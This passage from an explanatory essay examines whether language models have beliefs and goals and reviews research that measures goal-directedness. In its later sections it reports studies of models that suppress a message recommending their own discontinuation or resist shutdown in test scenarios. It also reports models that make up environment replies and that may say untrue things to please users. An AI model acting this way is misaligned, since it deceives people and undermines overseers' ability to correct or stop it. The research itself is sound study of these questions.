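The two sides therefore disagree about cases in which the pattern exists but no such state does. Dennett's example was a chess program that tended to bring its queen out early. It had no rule specifically for this, and the tendency came from many other rules working together. An interpretivist can say that the program thinks it should get its queen out early. Fodor would deny it, because no representation with that content causes the moves. The interpretivist's description is useful to someone playing against the program, but Fodor's is more useful to a programmer who wants to change the habit, since there is no single record to edit.

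Beliefs that a system has never used are harder for representationalists to explain. Chalmers notes that anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, and so has infinitely many beliefs. No system could store them all. A representationalist can reply that a system stores some beliefs and works out others when it needs them. Reusable parts make this plausible. The courier does not need a separate record that corridor 3 or corridor 5 is blocked if it can work this out from its record that corridor 3 is blocked.

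In practice, researchers need criteria they can test. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four requirements for an internal state to count as a belief:

- It should be true in cases where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- It should fit with the system's other beliefs.
- It should occur across different subjects.
- It should usually help to produce the system's output.

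Current methods have trouble finding such states. Millière and Buckner describe probes trained to detect whether a language model represents statements as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They may have learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. This was a failure of recombination, since "not" is a very familiar word. But the failure was in the probes, and the models may still have had beliefs that the probes missed.

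### Function and history

An account of belief also has to explain how a belief can be false. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose brain responds to flies but sometimes also to bees. If the response represented whatever caused it, it would represent "a fly or a bee" and could never be wrong. Many philosophers therefore appeal to function. If the response evolved because it helped frogs catch flies, its function is to represent flies, and a response to a bee is a mistake. For the courier, training takes the place of evolution. Training favoured settings that made the record of each corridor match the corridor, so a record that does not match fails at its function.

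Researchers can sometimes trace an error to a false representation. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb, and a probe shows that the model represented the subject as plural. Millière and Buckner suggest changing only that representation to singular. If the model then produces the right verb, the false representation probably caused the mistake.

If a state's meaning depends on its history, it is hard to explain how a new combination can mean anything. Training can't have selected the courier's state for taking parcel 2 to room 4 with corridor 3 blocked, because that case never came up. Ruth Millikan addressed the same problem in honeybees, which can dance to advertise a place where no bee has found food before. She argued that the new dance gets its meaning from the general way dances correspond to places, which evolution selected. Likewise, if the courier builds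 its states from reusable parts, each part has a history, and so does the courier's way of combining them. Recombination therefore matters especially to someone who thinks meaning depends on history, because it lets a new state inherit a meaning.

Davidson posed the best-known challenge to such views. In his example, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person, who walks away and talks with the original's friends. The copy has no history, so if beliefs depend on history, it has no beliefs. The same would be true of a robot whose settings matched the courier's by luck, even though it would get the same score as the courier on every test. A defender can accept this and say that the lucky robot's records match the corridors but don't have the function of matching them. However, that difference doesn't matter for predicting where the robot will go next.

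### How far a pass should change our minds

For a representationalist, a pass is evidence about a hidden cause, and we can calculate how strong the evidence is. Suppose we think there is a probability of 0.2 that a model has reusable parts. Models with them pass a test 90% of the time, and models without them pass 30% of the time by using shortcuts. These figures are invented. After a pass, the probability that the model has reusable parts is

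(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 = 0.43.

The pass has more than doubled the probability, but the model still more likely lacks reusable parts than has them. Now suppose that better controls cut the pass rate of models without them to 5%. A pass then gives

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 = 0.82.

Blocking shortcuts helps far more than making the test easier for models that have the ability. If models with reusable parts always passed, but the others still passed 30% of the time, the probability that a passing model has reusable parts would rise only from 0.43 to 0.45. The starting probability matters too. After a pass, a sceptic who began at 0.05 would move to 0.14 without controls that block shortcuts and to 0.49 with them.

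Asking more questions may not make up for weak controls, because a shortcut that works on one question usually works on similar ones. One correct answer triples the odds (0.9/0.3), but ten would multiply them by 59,049, and raise the probability above 0.999, only if the questions were independent.

For instance, suppose a quarter of the models without reusable parts have a shortcut that works on all ten questions, and the rest answer each question correctly one time in 15 by luck. Their overall pass rate on any one question is still 30%, since 0.25 + 0.75/15 = 0.30. Almost none of them get all ten right without the shortcut, so 25% of them pass the whole set. If 90% of models with reusable parts also pass the whole set, the probability after ten correct answers is

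0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.18 / 0.38 = 0.47.

Nine more similar questions raised the probability only from 0.43 to 0.47. One question of a different kind could raise it much more. Suppose that, among the models that passed all ten, 90% of those with reusable parts pass the new question but only 5% of the others do. A pass would then raise the probability from 0.47 to 0.94. Lake and Baroni's ten phrases are a real example of similar questions.

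These calculations give the probability that a model has reusable parts, but a belief requires more than reusable parts. If half of the models with reusable parts use them as beliefs, and that half is no more likely to pass the test than the other half, a 0.82 probability of reusable parts gives only a 0.41 probability of beliefs. To raise the probability of beliefs, we would need a different test, such as giving the robot a false report about corridor 3.

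Interpretivists don't need to infer a hidden cause, but they still have to judge a large pattern of behaviour from a small sample. Correct answers to ten similar questions show that a system is reliable at one thing. A belief should affect many kinds of behaviour, so varied tests are better evidence for interpretivists as well.

### Do language models qualify?

Some systems built on language models seem designed to meet Fodor's conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss "language agents", in which a program around the model stores observations, plans and goals as ordinary sentences and feeds them back to the model. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put several such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions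 in its plans. Its stored sentences have meanings and affect its behaviour, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that its language of thought is English. They argue that such agents have beliefs and desires on almost all the main accounts of those states.

Whether a sentence in a file labelled "desire" is a desire depends on how the model uses it, not on the label, just as an input g is not a goal merely because it is called one. The invitations are fairly good evidence that the party guided the agent's actions, because the description did not list the conversations the agent would need to have. But the designers supplied the idea of the party, so it was an instructed goal.

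Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about language models and the chatbots built on them. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but leave open whether models act on those representations in a stable enough way to have beliefs and desires. The best evidence comes from agents that write software, which break a large task into smaller ones, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. An interpretivist could easily describe these agents as having beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the job. But the user sets the goal, and an agent may begin each session with no memory of the last. Millière and Buckner report a similar distinction by Patrick Butlin, who counts a system as an agent if it learns to choose actions that help it achieve a goal, but holds that to have desires it must also reason with its goals and learn a coherent set of them.

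Lederman and Mahowald give an example that favours attributing beliefs. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may answer that Lu reads French and holds office hours. The belief that Lu is a professor explains these answers more simply than a full account of the model's training data and weights, which would be hard to use for predictions. Even if the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we might correctly predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent, an interpretivist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

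Lederman and Mahowald also describe models that invent names, such as one that used "Marion Starlight" as a new name for Robespierre in a story. On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone only if the person introducing it intends it to. They take this as some evidence that models have intentions, but one could instead deny that the name refers to anyone, or change the theory.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare language model has no beliefs because it has no access to a reality against which it could check its words. Knowing that "Burundi" probably follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan allows that a larger system built around a model might have beliefs, but denies that a simple chatbot does. This objection is weaker against today's software agents, which run their code, see it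 fail and correct it. They can at least check some of their claims against something other than text that people wrote.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the stronger claim that nothing in a language model could settle which meaning an ambiguous word has. When a person says "A bat is stuck in the window", their intention settles whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A model can't settle this, they argue, because it encodes "bat" with the same vector in both cases. In their view, any beliefs a model has are only about which tokens tend to occur together.

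The point about vectors is weak, since only a word's *initial* vector is the same in every context. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of a transformer updates a word's vector using the words before it. The vector for "bat" can therefore differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, used with the same frequencies, but with completely different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would end up exactly the same as one trained on ours and get the same score on every test of recombination, so the score can't show what the model's words or internal states are about. Someone who thinks that meaning depends on history can reply that the two models' states differ in meaning because they came from different communities. But this reply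 works only if training gave those states the function of representing the world and not just text. Millière and Buckner report a proposal that training on people's preferences could do this, because it favours factually accurate answers and so perhaps also internal states that track the facts.

Chalmers avoids much of this dispute by using generalized attitudes, a category broad enough to include a thermostat's. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he also speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief as interpretivists define a belief, but only to introduce a term, without making a claim about what belief is. With this vocabulary, the last step of the argument becomes true by definition. We can then discuss what a model will do without first deciding whether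 it has a mind, but the conclusion is also more modest.

### A model or a character?

The beliefs and goals that appear in a conversation might belong to a character the model is playing. Shanahan describes a simple chatbot called BOT, which adds hidden text to the user's question before passing it to the model. This text introduces a conversation between a person and a clever AI, which the model continues as it would a script. With a different introduction, it could write the lines of a liar or a pirate. A model that writes "I want to help you" may therefore not want to help anyone, just as an actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want to kill the king.

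Success on new combinations doesn't answer this objection. A good novelist can work out what a character would do in situations the novel never describes. A model that has read about pirates and space stations can probably write convincing lines for a pirate on a space station, but that doesn't mean the model wants treasure.

The objection fits the observation that a small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model might have a single goal in every conversation, such as pleasing the user, in which case it may often say things it doesn't believe. Chalmers takes a view like the first, arguing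 that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the model itself.

Researchers could test whether an aim belongs to a particular character by having one model play many different characters. If the model pursues the same aim when playing a pirate, a judge and a helpful assistant, the aim probably doesn't belong to any of them. But some of the good behaviour that Kutasov and colleagues trained into Claude may have been tied to the character called Claude, since the model behaved worse when the AI in a story had another name.

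The comparison with actors also fails when a model can take real actions. An actor can play Macbeth without hurting anyone. But if a program carries out whatever the model writes, a character's decision to delete a file deletes a real file, whether we think the character or the model wanted it gone. It makes sense to ask what the character believes and wants if we are predicting what such a system will do in one conversation, but we have to see what stays the same when the character changes to find out whether the model has a standing goal.

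## How goal-directedness is measured in language models

Many evaluations of language models state a goal in the prompt and score how well the model achieves it. A model may score poorly because it lacks the necessary abilities or because it doesn't fully use the ones it has. Goal-directedness is about how fully a model uses its abilities, so researchers must estimate those abilities separately to measure it.

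### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, place a model's average result on a scale. The bottom is the result of acting at random, and the top is the result the model could attain by making full use of its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (achieved − random) / (attainable − random).

A score of 1 means full goal-directedness, and 0 means the model did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the testers had underestimated the model's abilities.

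The tests take place in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model acts by writing commands, for example to measure block a or stack it on block b. Measurements are typically off by about 10% of the block's height, but the model can repeat them any number of times. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.

Everitt and colleagues estimate the result a model could attain from the errors it makes on a separate task, measuring a single block. They simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower. In each attempt, they add errors drawn from those recorded to the true heights, pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and note how tall the tower would really be. The average of these tower heights is the attainable result.

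Suppose there are four blocks. Two blocks chosen at random have an average total height of 15.0 cm, and the tallest two average 17.0 cm. A model that measures single blocks almost perfectly could therefore attain 17.0. If its towers average 16.4 cm, its score is

(16.4 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0) = 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.7.

Another model that built equally tall towers, but measured so badly that 16.4 cm was the best it could do, would score 1.0.

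Three other tasks are similar. In one, the model knows each block's height and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. Everitt and colleagues test separately how many arrangements it can think of, how accurately it works out their heights, and whether it picks the best one. In another, the model also has to build the towers, while the program replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

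### Results from eight older models

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also tried models trained to reason at length, but these often made up the environment's replies. Newer models have since surpassed the ones tested, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for judging current AI.

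Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score.

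The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly on a test in which a tower kept falling down and the model could either rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. This may be right, but all the tasks used the same simulated blocks, and differences in how well the models manage long tasks could produce the same ranking.

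### Not trying, or unable to combine skills?

The score counts any shortfall as weak pursuit of the goal. However, a model might be good at measuring and stacking separately but bad at combining them. That would be a failure of compositional generalization, and the model might still be pursuing the goal as well as it could.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model knows how the subtasks fit together. They checked the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although for the two-tower tasks they had to add a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about taking more measurements also suggests that it knew what to do. But a model can describe a plan correctly and still fail to carry it out.

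The researchers also tested whether the models fell short on the full task because its text was longer. They gave the Gemini models the subtasks one by one in a single conversation, which made the text at least as long. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length does not fully explain the shortfall. But each request also told the model what to do next, so the improvement could have come from receiving the plan or from having each measurement as a goal in its own right.

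To separate these explanations, testers could give the model the whole plan at the start, telling it to keep measuring until further readings no longer change which two blocks look tallest, and then to stack those two. If this closes the gap, the model's problem was working out how to combine its skills. If the model still takes too few readings, the testers could let a single command return the average of ten measurements. A model that had been saving effort should then do well, while one that can't use its measurements to choose blocks should still do badly.

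Encouragement is another useful control, because it shouldn't give a model a skill it lacks. Everitt and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told the answer didn't matter. So some of the shortfall was probably unused ability. Encouragement removed only part of the shortfall, though, and the rest could be due to either unused ability or a lack of skill.

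The score can also be too high. If a model measures every block only once, even when measuring is its whole task, it will seem to be bad at measuring. Its attainable result will then be low, so it could get a perfect score with very little effort. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones, which is plausible but may not hold for every model.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' ratings of their own motivation, given before and after each task, with their performance and the effort they show. If the ratings predicted effort among equally skilled models, they would help separate willingness from skill. But a model may have learned from human writing which tasks people find boring, so its ratings need not reflect its own goals.

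### How well does the goal predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict what it does. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer with no theory about the mouse would give each direction a probability of 0.5. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but pursues it imperfectly would predict best by giving the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8.

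The score is the average advantage of the prediction based on the goal, using natural logarithms of the probabilities:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the same, because its behaviour is just as predictable. A mouse scores zero if nothing it does affects whether it gets the cheese.

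Unlike Everitt and colleagues' score, MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't adjust for ability. Suppose one mouse has a blocked nose and can smell the right direction only 80% of the time, but always follows its nose. Another mouse smells perfectly but goes the right way only 80% of the time. Both score 0.19 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. On Everitt and colleagues' measure, the first mouse scores 1.0 and the second scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

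The result also depends on which possible target the researchers choose. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same situation can look perfectly directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. For a system that takes instructions, they say the target has to include the instruction. The courier robot, for example, would seem to have no preference among rooms if an observer ignored its slips.

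MacDermott and colleagues also note that their measure covers only the situations in which researchers observe the system. A false goal can predict behaviour as well as the true one if both lead to the same actions in those situations, as with the agent that learned to run past the coin. They suggest changing the situation to see which goal still predicts the system's behaviour.

### A language model in a maze

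Arghal and colleagues measured goal-directedness in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave the model a grid drawn in text symbols, and it had to reach a square marked G, one step at a time. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. It made no wrong moves on grids without inner walls, but a third of its moves were wrong in full mazes.

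They then rotated the grids, reflected them, exchanged their rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on how often the model succeeded or how accurate its moves were. A model with a habit of moving in one direction should have done worse on some of the altered grids. However, the goal was always the square marked G, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could pursue other goals equally well.

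Arghal and colleagues also tested the model with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. But on average 97.2% of its moves were optimal, so non-optimal moves towards the key made up only about 2% of all moves, and some of these would have gone that way by chance.

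In other grids, one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their prompt may also have contributed to the detour, because it explained at some length that the model must collect a key before it can open a door. The model may have been attracted to keys, or it may have mistakenly treated the key as necessary. Telling the model that the grid has no door should stop a detour caused by a mistaken belief, but not one caused by an attraction to keys.

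The model could always see the whole grid, so it never had to remember what it had found. In early trials with hidden squares, GPT-OSS-20B did badly, and even the much stronger GPT-5.1 moved towards dead ends it had already found. Arghal and colleagues left this version out because they could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or was not pursuing its goal.

### Maps and plans inside the model

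A wrong move can be sensible if the model has an inaccurate map. Arghal and colleagues looked for such a map by training probes on the model's internal activity just before it began to reason about its next move. The better probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% to 75% of the squares, compared with 39% for a simpler, linear probe. The better probe's map placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it was poor at locating walls.

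On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But on the smallest grids, the model's moves fit the real grid better than the recovered map: 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the map were right on the real grid, while only 48.3% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. Many of the mistakes in these maps therefore probably came from the probe rather than the model. On the largest grids, the two figures were almost equal.

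They also trained decoders to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. After the model had finished reasoning, the best decoder identified the next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using activity from before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. However, the model presumably often took several steps in the same direction, as people do when crossing a grid. A decoder that had learned this pattern would beat random guessing without detecting a plan.

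To test whether the model used this information, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a run in which the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing activity in one layer at a time did not change the model's chosen move in any of 456 trials, while replacing it in all layers at once always did. But replacing the activity for the whole grid in every layer is much like giving the model a different grid to read. The probes show that information about the map was present, but these experiments don't show that the model used the activity the probes read.

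Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found better evidence of use in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a model that writes code. They gave it two to four subtasks at a time, such as checking whether a list contains any palindromes. They found that 122 of its attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text, carried information about the next subtask. The model could put the output of these heads into words. Three tokens before it started a subtask, this description matched the code it was about to write at least 90% of the time.

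Sen Sharma and colleagues then copied the heads' output into a half-finished program in another language, C++. The model wrote C++ code for the same operation about 87% of the time on average. One would expect this of a goal, because the operation stayed the same while the means of carrying it out changed. The figures are somewhat generous, since they include partial matches. The researchers had also selected these heads because they could transfer an operation between languages on a simpler task.

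The model has other routes for this information besides the 122 heads. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped those heads from reading the task, the model could still do most of the subtasks. Its performance fell sharply only when the researchers blocked 250 heads. So if an intervention on one part of a network has little effect, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information there, because other parts may also carry it.

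The model's design also limits how long it can carry a goal forward from one token to the next. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it instead keeps rereading the task in the prompt, compares it with the code written so far, and works out what is left to do. When they changed what the heads read from the prompt partway through a subtask, the model switched to a different subtask. The goal they found was therefore an instructed one that depended on the prompt throughout.

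### What behaviour leaves open

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that will satisfy its hunger. Researchers can't tell which from a maze with only one piece of cheese. If every path leads into a black hole, even random wandering looks like a perfect way to reach it. And if two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which quickly makes the calculations unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the researchers' model of it, not a property of the system itself.

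One experiment can't distinguish between all possible goals. But if the researchers replace the cheese with bread, or feed the mouse beforehand, the three explanations predict different behaviour. A claim about a goal is always relative to the alternatives tested, but some such claims are still better than others.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that probes can't find goals inside a system, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and found that probes could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is a good reason to doubt that a probe trained on some networks will work on others. But it may still be possible to find a goal in a particular model's activity, as Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiments suggest.

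Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that prediction has limits even when we know the agent's goal and the agent is highly competent. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here A and B, to keep as many patients healthy as possible. The doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that controls their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree about ordinary patients but disagree about these new ones:

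| Share of patients who are healthy | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, on both world models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the other drug, on one world model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the other drug, on the other world model | 80% | 40% |

The AI prescribes B to ordinary patients whichever model it has. With one model it would also prescribe B to the new patients, and with the other it would switch to A. The doctors could not work out which it would do from any amount of data about ordinary patients.

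Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI knows that some conditions have changed but not how, observers can't rule out any decision it might make. Predictions also become weaker if the AI pursues something that is only related to its stated goal. Observing it under several different conditions narrows the possibilities. A model's score on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to what it will do under conditions that change what its actions achieve.

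### Changing the circumstances

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of 11 scenarios and collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 language models. In each scenario, the model could do something people would disapprove of. For example, an AI that selected important messages for a chief executive could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the AI.

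Six of the features should matter to a system acting strategically, such as whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, and whether the bad behaviour would work. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and instructions to act independently. The two groups predicted bad behaviour about equally well. The four features with the largest effects were stated goals, conflicts between goals, instructions not to misbehave and instructions about acting independently. Whether the behaviour would work was not among them, although it should matter a great deal to a system that acts to achieve an outcome.

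Järviniemi and colleagues studied changes in behaviour, not just how often it occurred, because frequency alone can be hard to interpret. If a model resists being shut down in a scenario designed to make it do so, it may have a general tendency to protect itself, or the researchers may simply have found a prompt that produces this behaviour. Comparing the same scenario with and without a threat to the model helps to distinguish these explanations.

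This comparison can still mislead if researchers keep adjusting a scenario until the model misbehaves, because almost any further change, including removing the threat, is then likely to reduce the misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore adjusted their scenarios using randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

### A test that combines these methods

A better test could adapt the courier's two errands and false sensor reading to a language model. Suppose a model has to build a tower from two of five blocks, and block c is of average height. The measuring tool sometimes reports that c is very tall and sometimes that it is very short. The prompt asks for either the tallest or the shortest possible tower. A model that uses its information in pursuit of its goal might include block c this often:

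| | Tool reports that c is tall | Tool reports that c is short |
|---|---|---|
| Build the tallest tower | 90% | 10% |
| Build the shortest tower | 10% | 90% |

The model uses c half the time whatever the tool reports, averaged over both goals, and half the time whatever the goal is, averaged over both reports. Järviniemi and colleagues' main analysis adds up the separate effects of each feature, so an analysis of that kind would find no effect here. The evidence of goal-directedness is that the report's effect on the model's choice reverses when the goal changes. A model that simply picked blocks with large numbers would use c when the tool reported that it was tall, even if the goal was to build the shortest tower.

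The false information should come from the tool rather than from a description in the prompt. Smith and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether a prompt has changed what a model believes or has led it to play a role. Ideally, the model would also use the heights for something else, such as deciding which blocks fit in a box, so testers could see whether the false report affects that too.

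The testers should vary the surroundings independently of the goal and the report. They could change the blocks' names, their order and the wording of the instructions, and add irrelevant text or a useless object like Arghal and colleagues' key. They should choose the conditions at random and decide in advance how to analyse the results, to avoid tailoring the test to what they expect.

Some combinations should be new to the model. Researchers who train the model themselves could train it on all four cases in the table for most blocks, but leave out one or two for block c. The complete sets for the other blocks keep the test fair because they rule out simpler rules that fit only some of the four cases. Researchers who use an existing model, whose training data may contain similar puzzles, could replace height with an invented property and explain it only in the prompt.

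Before giving the model the full task, testers should measure how well it reads the tool, compares heights and builds a tower it is told to build. If it does all three well but fails the full task, they can give it the plan and then reduce the effort required, as with the two-block towers.

Finally, the testers should look for the activity inside the model that carries the reported height of c and change it from tall to short, leaving the text the same. They could then do the same for the goal. As a control, they should make random changes of the same size, which should not have these effects. Since Arghal and colleagues' changes to single layers did nothing, the testers may have to change several layers together.

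The possible results would support different conclusions:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The report has opposite effects under the two goals, even in new combinations | The model combines separate information about heights and goals |
| The model picks blocks with large numbers whatever the goal | It has a learned response to large numbers |
| It follows familiar combinations but fails on new ones, despite having each skill | It has memorised cases or can't combine its skills |
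| A poor result improves when the model receives the plan | It had trouble working out how to combine its skills |
| With the plan, the result improves only when the task takes less effort | It was pursuing the goal weakly |
| Changing the internal record of c's height has opposite effects under the two goals | That record guides action as a belief does |
| Changing the internal record of the goal reverses the choice but leaves the model's answers about heights the same | The model uses a record of the goal that is separate from its record of the heights |
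| The useless object attracts the model in all surroundings | It has a learned attraction or an unintended goal |

A model that did well on every part of this test would have an instructed goal and information that guided its actions the way beliefs do, at least in this small world of blocks. To look for a standing goal, the testers would have to let the model choose what to build, as in the potion-brewing game, and then check that its choice wasn't just a habit.
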